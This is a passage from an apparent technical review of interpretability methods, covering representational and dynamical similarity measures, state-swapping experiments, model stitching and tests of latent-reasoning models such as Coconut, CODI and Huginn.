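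Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing states only across inputs with the same final answer. The strings 1011 and 1101 both have parity 1, so any difference between their states after two symbols cannot come from the final answer, but it could still come from the symbols instead of the running bit.

Changing the similarity measure is less promising. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases with cosine similarity. Ignoring variance altogether has the same drawback as standardising. This drawback is serious in their two-answer network because at most two dimensions of the final hidden layer could affect the output.

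### Computation without a readable pattern

A network could also compute with values that a linear probe cannot read. Suppose a parity network stores the first input bit in one coordinate and the parity of all the later bits in another, and combines them only to produce its output. The running parity is 1 when exactly one of the two coordinates is 1. No linear probe can reliably separate the states with parity 1 from those with parity 0, yet the network updates its state correctly at every step.

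Homomorphic encryption is a much stronger example, which Lampinen and colleagues use to show that a system can carry out a computation without having readable states. It calculates with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step turns one encrypted state into another, and decrypting any of these states gives the corresponding state of the original calculation. The steps happen in order, but the states are designed to be unreadable without the key.

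The example of homomorphic encryption shows that a network may be following a procedure even if every probe fails to find it. The example is not evidence that trained networks encrypt their intermediate results. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar computational demands may lead networks to use simpler formats.

### Comparing rules of movement

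RSA and CKA compare where states lie. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to compare how states move. It has three stages:

1. **Add earlier states.** Join each recorded state to several earlier ones, to make one long vector.
2. **Fit a linear rule.** Keep the $r$ most important directions in these vectors, and find the matrix $A$ that best predicts the next vector from the current one, $v_{t+1} \approx A v_t$.
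3. **Compare the rules.** Rotate or reflect one network's rule to match the other's as closely as possible, and measure the remaining difference:

$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C} \lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1} \rVert_F.$$

$C$ ranges over all rotations and reflections, and $r$ is called the rank of the fit.

The earlier states matter because the current one may not determine what comes next. Take the network from the previous section that counts modulo four by turning its state 90 degrees at each step. Its first unit goes 1, 0, −1, 0 and then repeats, so a 0 may precede either 1 or −1. Adding the previous value removes the ambiguity, since the next value is always minus the value two steps earlier. The rule for the pair $(x_t, x_{t-1})$ is

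$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is a turn of 90 degrees. A network whose states never change has the identity matrix as its rule. The DSA distance between the two is 2, whereas CKA could not distinguish the counter's turn from no movement at all.

A linear rule can describe nonlinear movement if the long vectors contain enough information. This follows from Koopman theory, which represents a nonlinear system exactly by a linear rule acting on functions of its state. The exact rule may need infinitely many functions, so DSA uses a finite approximation.

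### Tests of DSA

Ostrow and colleagues compared DSA with Procrustes distance, which measures the difference that remains between two sets of states after rotating one to fit the other. They trained 240 recurrent networks of several designs to remember the latest pulse, 1 or −1, on each of three channels. Earlier work had found that such networks solve the task with the same arrangement of eight stable states, one for each combination of pulses. Procrustes distance grouped the networks by design. DSA distances were close to zero, and a classifier could barely identify a network's design from them.

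Another test covered the opposite case, using three kinds of network that accumulate evidence for a decision in different ways. The inputs were tuned so that the average trajectories were indistinguishable. DSA still separated the three kinds almost perfectly by using the noise in individual runs, because a small disturbance dies out, persists or grows depending on how the network accumulates evidence.

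Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, ran further tests that included CKA. In the first test, they took sections of the Lorenz attractor, a standard chaotic system, and added a different sample of noise to each of two copies. A good measure should change little as the noise shrinks. In the second, they mixed another section into one copy and gradually faded it out, which should make the measured difference fall linearly.

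| Test | DSA | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in dissimilarity as noise falls (lower is better) | 0.017 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Fit to a straight line as the second section fades ($R^2$, higher is better) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Guilhot and colleagues call this advantage very slight. DSA's raw distance also stayed furthest from zero when the underlying movement was the same, so it is hard to interpret without a comparison.

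The difference was clearer in recurrent networks that learned component skills. The full task was to compare two signals, wait, and choose the weaker one. Earlier research had shown that networks build their solution to such a task from the dynamics they learned on its parts. Networks trained on all the parts should therefore have dynamics most similar to those of networks that learned the full task freely, followed by networks trained on some of the parts and then untrained networks. With 72 networks for each training schedule, only DSA ranked the groups in this order.

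DSA distance was also the only one of the three that rose with the gap in accuracy between two networks, but it explained only 12% of the variation in that gap across 3,456 comparisons made during training. Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a network looks up its answers or computes them.

The researchers then applied DSA to Mamba, a state-space model, which updates a hidden state with each input in a sequence. Mamba learned the full task 2.7 times as fast as the recurrent networks, but most trained models seemed to have much the same dynamics as untrained ones. The clear exception was a group that could adjust only its input weights. Guilhot and colleagues, who describe the analysis as exploratory, suggest that Mamba's initial dynamics are already rich enough for these simple tasks, and that training mostly changes how later layers read the state. If they are right, two models can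 have similar dynamics even when only one has learned the task, just as the adding and subtracting networks have the same states.

### What DSA cannot decide

DSA treats a network as if it ran without outside input, which can make one network look like two different ones. For example, a parity network might store the running parity bit as 1 or −1. On a string of zeros the bit never changes, so DSA fits multiplication by 1, while on a string of ones the bit flips at every step, so DSA fits multiplication by −1. DSA would then assign a distance of 2 to two runs of the same network.

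*InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by fitting a separate term for the input, $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$. In simulations that recorded only two of each system's 20 dimensions, InputDSA scored 0.94 and DSA 0.6 on how cleanly they grouped systems with the same internal rule, where 1 is the best possible score. But InputDSA adds the input's effect to the state's, and no such sum can represent parity, where the input determines whether the bit keeps its sign or flips.

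The separation is still informative in other tasks. In an article on the same method, Huang and Rajan (2026) describe simulated flies that learned to track an odour. The five best and five worst differed clearly in how they responded to input, but not significantly in their internal dynamics, so comparing internal dynamics alone would not have distinguished the successful flies from the unsuccessful ones.

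Looped transformers have a related problem, even though their input stays the same throughout a run. In the ring task, the links in the prompt determine where each node leads, so the moves differ from ring to ring. A single rule fitted to runs on many rings could miss these differences.

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, make a more basic objection. Two systems follow the same rule if some relabelling $h$ matches their states one to one, so that updating and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then updating:

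$$h(f(x)) = g(h(x)).$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the two update rules. DSA searches over the set of rotations and reflections of the fitted matrices, which differs from the set of valid relabellings.

Two systems that follow the same rule can therefore be far apart in DSA distance. Godara and colleagues tested two simple rules that move a state closer to a fixed point. One of them halves the remaining distance at every step, as the gradual lookup does. They compared each rule with a smoothly relabelled copy. The average DSA distance, adjusted for rank, rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the relabelling became stronger. The distance measured by their own method, which searches only over valid relabellings, never rose above about 0.08. However, they gave their method the family of relabellings they had used, which would rarely be known for a trained network.

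Two systems can also follow different rules when the distance between them is zero. One example uses systems that shift an endless sequence of symbols one place at each step. The shift leaves a sequence unchanged only if it repeats a single symbol, so a system with two symbols has two fixed points and a system with three symbols has three. No relabelling can turn two fixed points into three, so the systems are different. Yet their exact Koopman descriptions match after a rotation, so better data would not correct the error of treating them as the same.

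The result also depends on choices made in the fit. Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* that too high a rank adds spurious patterns and too low a rank loses real ones, and they offer a way to choose the rank automatically. The number of earlier states, or delays, in each vector also needs tuning, as *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) points out. Ostrow and colleagues used 75 delays for the pulse-memory networks. A looped transformer that runs for 16 loops doesn't produce enough states for even one vector of that length, so researchers would have to use far fewer delays and combine many runs.

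A better fit to the hidden states cannot distinguish two methods that produce the same movement. Suppose two networks must double the number 2. The first has stored the answer 4 and halves its distance to 4 at every step. The second halves its current value and adds the input at every step, using the rule $x \leftarrow x/2 + 2$. Starting from 0, both go through 2, 3 and 3.5 on the way to 4, so any measure applied to these values will give the same result for both. A researcher could tell them apart by replacing the 2 with a 5 partway through the run. The second network would then head for 10, while the first would still settle at 4 because it had already retrieved its answer.

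## Swapping states between runs to test what is used

Changing an input partway through a run can distinguish two methods that produce the same movement. Copying in a hidden state from a run on another problem gives researchers more control, because they can choose which information changes and at which step. On the ring task, these swaps often redirected the answer, but the copied state might already have contained the other run's answer. Researchers can check for this by using two problems that differ at a single known depth.

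### Designing the swap

Cheng and Zhang built such pairs for graph reachability. Suppose the links form two chains, R→A→B→C→D and S→E→F→G→H, and the question is whether R leads to D or H. The answer is D. Exchanging the ends of B→C and F→G gives B→G and F→C, so R now leads to H. Every point still has the same number of links in and out, and the links come in the same order in the prompt. A model that only counted links at each point would therefore give the same answer to both problems.

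The test has three stages:

1. Run the model on both problems and save the hidden state after every step.
2. Run the original problem again, but at step $t$ replace the state with the one from the changed problem. Leave the prompt and the earlier steps alone.
3. Let the model recompute the remaining steps, and see whether it now answers H.

Suppose the model follows one link per step. After two steps both runs have reached B, so swapping their states changes nothing and the model continues to D. After three steps the original run has reached C and the changed run has reached G. Copying the state for G into the original run leads to H, because both problems contain the link G→H. The table gives the expected answer for a change at each depth.

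| Changed link | Copy after step 1 | Copy after step 2 | Copy after step 3 | Copy after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | H | H | H | H |
| Second | D | H | H | H |
| Third | D | D | H | H |
| Fourth | D | D | D | H |

The H's form a triangle because shallow changes take effect at early steps and deep changes only at later ones. A model that retrieved a stored answer at step 2 would switch to H from that step onwards, no matter which link had changed. A model that ignored its hidden states and answered from the prompt would answer D in every case. A model that searched backwards from D and H would reverse the triangle, because changes to the last link would take effect first.

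*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* works out the patterns that several other procedures would produce in models that track rearrangements. The test uses two series that differ only in their first rearrangement. At a chosen layer, the researchers copy the states at all positions up to a chosen one from one run into the other. If the model works from left to right at one position per layer, copying the first ten positions switches the answer up to layer 10. After that, the effect of the first rearrangement has moved to later positions. If the model combines neighbouring blocks, the number of positions they must copy grows exponentially with depth. The trained models showed no sign of the left-to-right pattern, which agrees with the probe results described earlier.

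### Five versions of one transformer

Cheng and Zhang trained five versions of a four-layer transformer from scratch on 400,000 graph problems with paths of three to six hops, then tested them on paths of seven to twelve hops.

| Version | What happens before the answer | Accuracy on longer paths |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | Clearly below both latent versions |
| Written reasoning | The model writes out the links on the shortest path | Lowest |
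| Blank steps | The model processes six copies of one learned token | Clearly below both latent versions |
| Full-latent | The model produces six hidden vectors, feeding each into the next step, and can also reread the prompt | High |
| Bottleneck-latent | The model produces six hidden vectors in the same way, but must answer from them alone | Highest, by a small margin |

The training data for the two latent versions contained no intermediate steps. On short paths, both were almost perfect.

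The direct and blank-step versions relied partly on the number of links into each candidate. In the longer test problems, both candidates have one incoming link, so this number no longer distinguishes them. The drop in accuracy may therefore come partly from losing this clue and not only from the longer paths.

The written-reasoning version had learned to write correct paths, but it also used a shortcut. Cheng and Zhang made pairs of graphs in which two points followed the start and only one led to the right candidate. They then changed which of the two had more incoming and fewer outgoing links. The model tended to choose the point with fewer incoming and more outgoing links, and both its first written step and its final answer were less accurate when that point was the wrong one. The same change had little effect on the other four versions.

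### Similarity to a search

Cheng and Zhang also used RSA to compare the models' states with a forward search. They defined the frontier at depth $d$ as the set of points reachable in exactly $d$ hops. If a model searches forwards, its early states should best match the shallow frontiers and its later states the deeper ones.

Their *diagonality* score measures this progression. For each depth, they rank the RSA values across the model's steps and rescale the ranks to run from 0 to 1. They then add up one rank per depth in three ways. $S_{\text{static}}$ is the best total from a single fixed step, $S_{\text{top}}$ is the best total with a free choice of step at each depth, and $S_{\text{fwd}}$ is the best total when the chosen step can never move backwards as depth increases. The score is

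$$\text{Diagonality} = \frac{S_{\text{fwd}} - S_{\text{static}}}{S_{\text{top}} - S_{\text{static}}}.$$

If the denominator is 0, the score is 0. Take these ranks:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Depth 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Depth 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The best fixed step is step 2, with a total of 2. The best forward path picks the three 1s, for a total of 3, and the best free choice also totals 3. The score is (3 − 2)/(3 − 2) = 1. If the rows came in the opposite order, no forward path could total more than 2, and the score would be 0.

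The score uses ranks, so it ignores how strong the match is. RSA values of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 produce the same ranks as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. A small table can also score well by luck. With three depths and three steps, random RSA values would give a perfect score about 26% of the time. With nine depths and six steps, this falls to about 0.02%.

The bottleneck version had the highest and most consistent diagonality, followed by the full-latent version. The written-reasoning version showed some progression, and the direct and blank-step versions showed almost none. No version consistently matched a backward search.

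### Where similarity and swaps disagree

Going by RSA, both latent versions seem to search forwards. Cheng and Zhang then ran the swap test on these two and on the blank-step version. The triangle was clear in the bottleneck version, weaker in the full-latent version and absent in the blank-step version.

The full-latent version may still use its hidden vectors despite its weaker triangle, because it can reread the prompt when it answers. The prompt still describes the original links, which conflict with the copied vector. Aswal and colleagues found an extreme case in Coconut, which can also reread the prompt. On ProsQA, copying in all the hidden vectors from a run on the original question did nothing to restore its answer, whereas copying the prompt states restored much of the model's original output. RSA can therefore detect search-like states even when the answer does not mainly depend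 on them.

The bottleneck version solves paths of up to twelve hops with six vectors, so it does not make exactly one hop per step. Cheng and Zhang call its procedure a "soft" loop. As further evidence, they tested the models with five or seven steps instead of six. The bottleneck version's accuracy barely changed, while the full-latent version did worse with five steps and the blank-step version did worse with seven.

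### The parts that carry out the search

To find out which parts of the bottleneck version do this, Cheng and Zhang divided it into 20 components: 16 attention heads, which copy information between positions, and four MLPs. They removed components one at a time by replacing their outputs with averages. They accepted a removal if the remaining network agreed with the full one on at least 90% of problems and preferred one candidate over the other by nearly the same amount.

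With only the eight remaining components, the network made the same choice as the full model 91.9% of the time. This figure measures agreement, not accuracy, and the 90% rule largely determined it in advance. Problems not used in the selection give stronger evidence. On those, the eight components agreed with the full model 90.9% of the time, compared with 55.8% for eight random components and 52.7% for the network without the selected eight. Guessing between the two candidates would give about 50%.

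The reduced network also responded to swaps much as the full network did. On eight-hop problems with a change at the fourth link, swapping states increased the share of switched answers by up to 63.9 percentage points, compared with 69.9 for the full network. Random sets of eight components showed little of this effect. The selection covered only the updates from one hidden vector to the next, so the full network still processed the prompt and produced the answer.

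One attention head in the last layer appears to retrieve the links. Swapping the starting points of two links had its effect mainly through the head's keys, which determine where it attends, while swapping the end points had its effect mainly through the head's values, which determine what it copies. The MLP in the same layer then helps add the new points to the hidden vector for the next step. Each step is thus a lookup in the prompt followed by an update, and the next lookup depends on the result.

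### Computing the right answer while recalling a wrong one

A swap or deletion can show that an answer depends on an intermediate result, but the answer may still come from memory. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on questions where 5% of the answers were wrong. The models could reproduce those wrong answers only by memorising them.

One task was to add two four-digit numbers. The other was to answer two-hop questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", where Adam's mentor is the intermediate result. By the end of training, the models reproduced the memorised wrong answers and answered new questions correctly almost every time.

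The addition model learned the rule before the exceptions. By step 4,000 of training, it gave the correct sum for almost all the questions with wrong training answers, even though it had never seen those correct sums. At about step 5,000, it began to switch to the memorised answers.

On questions where the models gave a memorised answer, they were often computing the correct one too. At the addition model's second-to-last layer, the logit lens gave the correct first digit on about 50% of these questions and the memorised first digit on about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. In the two-hop model, a linear probe could identify the correct person on more than 30% of such questions, compared with 5% for guessing.

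Du and colleagues then removed the mentor from the two-hop model's hidden state by deleting one probe direction after another until new probes identified the mentor less than 10% of the time. The probability of the memorised answer fell substantially, although a table linking whole questions to answers would not need the mentor. On new questions, the probability of the correct answer fell more.

Memorising and computing can thus occur in the same run, and recall can depend on the computation. So damage from deleting an intermediate result does not show, as is often inferred, that the model computed its final answer. Swapping the intermediate result is more informative. If researchers replaced Adam's mentor with another person, a computed answer should change to that person's crush, while a memorised answer to the original question should either stay the same or break down.

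Du and colleagues also copied MLP activations from the addition model saved at training step 1,000 into the final model. Recall of the memorised wrong answers dropped sharply, while answers to new sums barely changed. For 3536 + 4028, one neuron's activation had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18 during memorisation, which helped the final model give the memorised 6108 instead of the correct 7564. The model seems to have stored the wrong answers as small exceptions within its existing method for addition.

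They conclude that the memories are spread across several parts of the input and the intermediate results, because disabling important attention heads generally weakened recall only moderately. But a lookup table with duplicate entries might also survive such damage. The experiments needed memorised answers that were wrong, because a correct one matches the computed answer and the logit lens cannot tell them apart.

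### States the model would never reach

Swapping only part of a state can create a combination that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 units from its centre. Such a state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect what the later layers compute, but it can also activate a pathway the model never normally uses.

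*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) describes how such a pathway can make a swap appear to succeed. Suppose the first coordinate of a state is 1 in run A and −1 in run B, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second coordinate can change the answer, but it is 0 in every normal run, so the two states are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If researchers swap only the part of the state along the diagonal direction (1, 1), run B's state becomes (0, 1). The answer changes because the second coordinate is now 1, although the model was using neither coordinate to produce its answer.

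Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers can detect this problem. They planted hidden pathways in four language models and designed them to stay inactive on every normal test prompt. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", measuring how far the altered state lay from the nearest natural one did worse than chance at identifying which successful swaps had used a planted pathway.

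The risk was greatest when an optimiser chose which part of the state to swap. On the same task, 81% to 100% of the successes from these searches came mainly through planted pathways, except where the researchers had kept every neuron within its normal range. In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found no successful whole-state swaps that relied on neurons outside their normal range. However, their check caught 80% to 94% of the false successes when a planted pathway pushed neurons outside that range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unusual.

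Swapping whole states is therefore safer than searching for a small part that works. But because the swapped state comes from a run with a different prompt, it may still be one the network wouldn't normally produce in the new run.

### Backup routes

A swap may also understate how much the network uses a state, because other parts of the network compensate for the change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation, usually incomplete, in models of many sizes and families.

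Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this apparent repair is not a response to damage. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 to an answer's score, and a later part always subtracts 40% of that signal. Together they add 6. Deleting the first part removes both effects, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10, as if the network had repaired the other 4.

They tested this idea by gradually weakening a key signal in four language models that judged whether statements were true. Of the 81 later components they examined, 52 opposed the signal roughly in proportion to its strength, whereas a backup that switched on would do nothing until the signal fell below some level. Under either explanation, a weak effect from swapping a state doesn't prove that the model ignores it.

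The result of a swap also depends on its direction. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two parts of a model, A and B. If either part is enough for the right answer, copying A's state from a successful run into a failed one restores the answer, but copying A's state from a failed run into a successful one has no effect because B still works. If the model needs both parts, the first swap doesn't restore the answer, and the second breaks it.

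The difference between the two effects has a name in Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They call it the interaction:

$$\text{INT} = \text{(loss from copying in a bad state)} - \text{(gain from copying in a good state)}.$$

If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the interaction is −1 when either part alone is enough and 1 when the model needs both. They measured both effects for every attention head in several language models and compared the two rankings. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings correlated at 0.996 in the smallest GPT-2. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in larger models. This is another reason to use problems that differ at only one depth and to run the swap in both directions.

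### Copying too early or too late

The same swap can fail or succeed depending on where researchers make it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), copying the state at the position that predicts the answer never redirected the answer at layers 0 to 2, but did so 92% to 98% of the time at the best layer in the larger models. The early layers may still matter, because the relevant information may not yet have reached that position.

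In a late swap, by contrast, the copied state may already contain the other run's answer. Researchers should try the swap at every step and use probes or the logit lens to find when that answer first becomes readable. Successful swaps before that point are the best evidence that later steps help compute the answer.

### Aligning two networks

Researchers can also swap states between networks to test whether one network can use what another has stored. In the simplest method, *model stitching*, they train a map that converts a sender's hidden state into an input for a receiver's later layers, and the receiver produces the answer.

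Stitching can succeed too easily. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that small image-recognition networks reached high accuracy when a state from a later layer of the sender replaced one from an earlier layer of the receiver, even if the layers were far apart. They suspect that the map produces states that happen to give the right output without matching the receiver's own states. A late layer may already hold most of the answer, in which case the map needs to convey little else.

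Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, proposes a stricter test:

1. Learn a rotation for each network that separates a shared part of the state from the rest.
2. Exchange the shared part in both directions between the networks, and also between runs of the same network.
3. Check whether each receiver behaves as the copied information requires, and report the accuracy for the worst direction.

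One test used a counting task like the one described earlier. If the sender has counted seven tokens and the receiver three, the receiver should produce seven responses after the swap. Recurrent networks trained from different seeds could exchange counts. Exchanges between recurrent networks and transformers worked poorly, although their hidden states looked more alike under RSA and CKA. The transformers recompute the count from the earlier tokens, so a copied hidden state does not replace it.

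RSA also made the opposite error by giving low scores to the input layers of recurrent networks that differed only in their seed, although these networks could use one another's input states.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests mappings between language models by making a small change to one model's state, using the mapping to transfer that change to the other model, and comparing the effects on both outputs. This test accepted all four genuine mappings and rejected every false one tried. CKA cannot tell genuine mappings from false ones because it compares the two sets of states without using the proposed mapping. Randomly rotating a mapping destroyed its ability to predict the other model's states but left CKA unchanged.

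The result also depends on which maps researchers allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a sufficiently flexible map can align any algorithm with any network. In its experiments, swaps through such maps were almost perfectly accurate even in networks with random weights, so the map itself could be doing the computation. Allowing only rotations avoids much of this problem, but may fail to detect that two networks store the same value if no rotation can match the forms they store it in.

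A swap could also succeed between two networks that have both recalled their answers. To test for computation, researchers should swap states partway through and give the receiving network different inputs for the remaining steps, as in the earlier parity swap between 1011 and 1101.

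## Applying the tests to models that reason in hidden states

Coconut, CODI and Huginn are language models that can do some of their reasoning in hidden vectors instead of words. Coconut and CODI produce a fixed number of vectors, usually six, between a marker that starts the reasoning and one that ends it. Each vector becomes the model's next input, and the model writes its answer after the last one.

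Coconut and CODI differ mainly in how they learn to reason in hidden states. Coconut starts as a model that writes out its reasoning, and training replaces the written steps one at a time with hidden vectors. CODI trains on written and hidden reasoning together, and training makes its hidden state just before the answer similar in both modes. Neither method specifies what any one vector should contain.

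Huginn is a looped transformer that runs its loop for every token it writes. Two opening blocks process the text, four blocks repeat, and two closing blocks produce the next token. With 16 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 blocks. The loop starts from random numbers and receives the opening blocks' output again on every pass.

### Whether the answers depend on the hidden steps

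If a model reasons in its hidden vectors, removing them should make its answers worse. Aswal and colleagues tested this on small models based on GPT-2, using the graph task ProsQA and school arithmetic problems. They included the control with blank steps and a version of Coconut that sometimes trained on a different stage of the replacement schedule.

| Model | Graph task, with steps | Graph task, steps removed | Arithmetic, with steps | Arithmetic, steps removed |
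|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, varied schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Blank steps | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On the graph task, most of the models did just as well without the vectors, so a search-like pattern in those vectors cannot explain their accuracy. On arithmetic, Coconut and CODI got much worse without the vectors, but the varied version of Coconut improved. This may be because some stages of its training used written reasoning, and it went back to writing out its reasoning when it had no vectors. It scored 39.1%, close to the 41.9% scored by a model that always writes out its reasoning.

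Removing the hidden vectors may exaggerate their importance, because ordinary training never teaches Coconut or CODI to answer arithmetic questions immediately. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* describes models trained to answer in three ways: immediately, after hidden vectors, or after written reasoning. On arithmetic, immediate answers ranged from 5.9 percentage points worse than answers after hidden vectors to 2.4 points better, depending on the model. Answers after written reasoning were 3.5 to 29.3 points better than answers after hidden vectors. A model can therefore rely on its hidden vectors even if similar training could have taught it to do nearly as well without them.

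In the same work, the researchers looked for complete solutions to arithmetic problems in the vectors. In one problem, someone completes three crossword puzzles at 10 minutes each and eight sudoku puzzles at 5 minutes each, and the model must find the total time. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When the researchers applied the logit lens to Coconut's vectors, 30, 40 and 70 each became the most likely token at some point, in that order. Across models, they recovered a full solution for 65% to 93% of correctly answered questions.

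Their search accepted a number if it was among the ten most likely tokens at a position, so some small numbers would match by chance. Aswal and colleagues also found intermediate results in the control with blank steps, more often than in CODI. In every model they tested, a vector's place in the sequence matched the corresponding step of the solution much less closely for later steps. The vectors often contain the right numbers, but this doesn't mean that each vector carries out one step.

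### CODI on a task with known steps

Liang and Pan could test this more directly because their multiply-and-add task has only one correct intermediate result at each stage. They trained a small CODI with three layers and six hidden vectors.

On two-hop problems, which have three inputs and one intermediate result, the logit lens gave that result an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71 across the six vectors. Linear probes could also read it from all six. Liang and Pan then changed the second input and restored the original state at one position to see if this repaired the answer. Restoring it at the marker that starts the reasoning brought accuracy back to 100%. The repair worked about 80% of the time at the first vector and 70% at the second, but never at the later ones.

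They also swapped in states from problems with a different intermediate result but the same last input. In a separate test, they let the answer position read only one of the markers and vectors. The table shows some of the results.

| Position | Answers switched to the other problem's by a swap | Accuracy when the answer can read only this position |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Vector 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
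| Vector 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Vector 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Vector 6 | 0% | 28% |
| End marker | 0% | 4% |

The model probably computes the intermediate result at the start marker, before it produces any vectors, and then copies it into several of them. Changing the start marker's state changes all the copies. Changing the fifth vector leaves the earlier copies intact, so the answer stays the same even though the fifth vector alone would sometimes have been enough. The result is readable throughout because the vectors store it, not because each vector performs another operation.

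The last input reaches the answer without passing through the six vectors. Probes could not decode it from those vectors, and restoring it there never corrected the answer. Restoring the state at the answer position after the second layer, however, corrected every answer. The model therefore seems to combine the stored intermediate result with the last input just before it answers.

Three-hop problems give better evidence that a model works through steps in order. In most of the models Liang and Pan trained, the first intermediate result was readable in the early vectors and the second was most readable at the end marker. Repairs followed the same order, with restoring the first two inputs working best at the early vectors and restoring the third at the end marker. The last input again went straight to the answer position. In some runs, however, only the second intermediate result was readable.

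On longer problems, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable, but when both were, they could still appear in order. In one five-hop example, the fourth value was readable in the early vectors and the fifth towards the end. On 31-hop problems, varying the number of vectors from one to 20 did not reliably make more of the sequence readable.

The intermediate results can also appear in order in a transformer with no hidden vectors. Liang and Pan trained a three-layer model to give only the final answer, and every intermediate result on five-hop problems was readable as the model processed the inputs. Almost none were readable in a five-layer version.

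### When earlier results no longer matter

As mentioned earlier, some multiplications erase earlier values, which may be why CODI drops early results. Suppose the next input is 10 and the constant to add is 1. If the modulus is 50, running values of 3 and 8 lead to the same result:

$$3 \times 10 + 1 = 31, \qquad 8 \times 10 + 1 = 81 \equiv 31 \pmod{50}.$$

From then on, it makes no difference whether the value was 3 or 8. After a second multiplication by 10, every starting value leads to 11, so no information about the starting value remains. With a modulus of 53, 3 and 8 lead to 31 and 28, and no later nonzero input can make the two results equal.

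Multiplying by $x$ modulo $m$ merges the possible values in groups of size $\gcd(x, m)$, the largest number that divides both, so no values merge when this is 1. With a modulus of 50, 29 of the 49 possible inputs merge values, though most of these merge them only in pairs. A network can therefore answer many long problems by keeping a rough summary of the early inputs and working through the last few exactly.

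Accuracy varied widely with the modulus. These figures cover sequences of up to 32 inputs.

| Modulus | Factors | CODI | Immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 | 91.1% | 45.6% |
| 45 | 3 × 3 × 5 | 67.1% | 39.9% |
| 42 | 2 × 3 × 7 | 66.4% | 35.7% |
| 50 | 2 × 5 × 5 | 44.0% | 25.8% |
| 44 | 2 × 2 × 11 | 34.2% | 18.4% |
| 49 | 7 × 7 | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| 46 | 2 × 23 | 16.7% | 5.9% |
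| 41 | prime | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 43 | prime | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| 47 | prime | 8.3% | 2.1% |

Composite moduli differ in how long the network must track earlier values. With 46, only one of the 45 possible inputs, 23, erases the remainder after division by 23, so the network must track that remainder through most of the sequence, almost as if the modulus were prime. With 48, about a third of the inputs are multiples of 3 and about half are even, so earlier values soon stop mattering.

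With prime moduli, the intermediate results largely disappeared from CODI's vectors, but CODI was also failing the task. Their disappearance therefore doesn't show that it had found a hidden shortcut or memorised the answers. With a modulus of 41, a model that solved only sequences of one or two inputs and guessed the rest would score about 8.5%, if all lengths count equally. A model that wrote out its reasoning scored 100% with the same modulus, so the task was learnable.

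Liang and Pan repeated the experiment without arithmetic. Each input selected one of eight fixed tables, which gave the next state for each of the 50 possible states. Some tables kept all 50 states distinct, and others merged some of them by giving them the same next state. On five-hop problems, CODI showed every intermediate result when all the tables merged states, only late results when the tables were mixed, and no reliable sequence when none merged states.

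This supports the idea that forgettable history affects what CODI stores, but the effect is more complicated than it appeared in the first experiment. CODI kept the most when every table merged states, whereas it should have kept the least if it simply dropped whatever it could. Merging makes the task easier, which may leave the model enough capacity to work through every step. On problems of two to four hops, the intermediate results appeared even when no table merged any states. Liang and Pan conclude that the change depends on how difficult the task is for the model, given its training, and not just on the number of hops.

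### Changing the vectors on ordinary questions

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested Coconut and CODI on ordinary questions by setting one of the six vectors to zero and recomputing the later ones. On school arithmetic problems, this changed 10% to 20% or more of answers in several models. On questions about everyday knowledge, it usually changed fewer than 10%. The effect depended on which vector they removed, and answers from larger base models were more stable.

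The test shows that individual vectors can affect the answer, but a vector of zeros contains no alternative intermediate result for the model to continue from. The model may also never normally produce such a vector, and that alone could have changed some of the answers.

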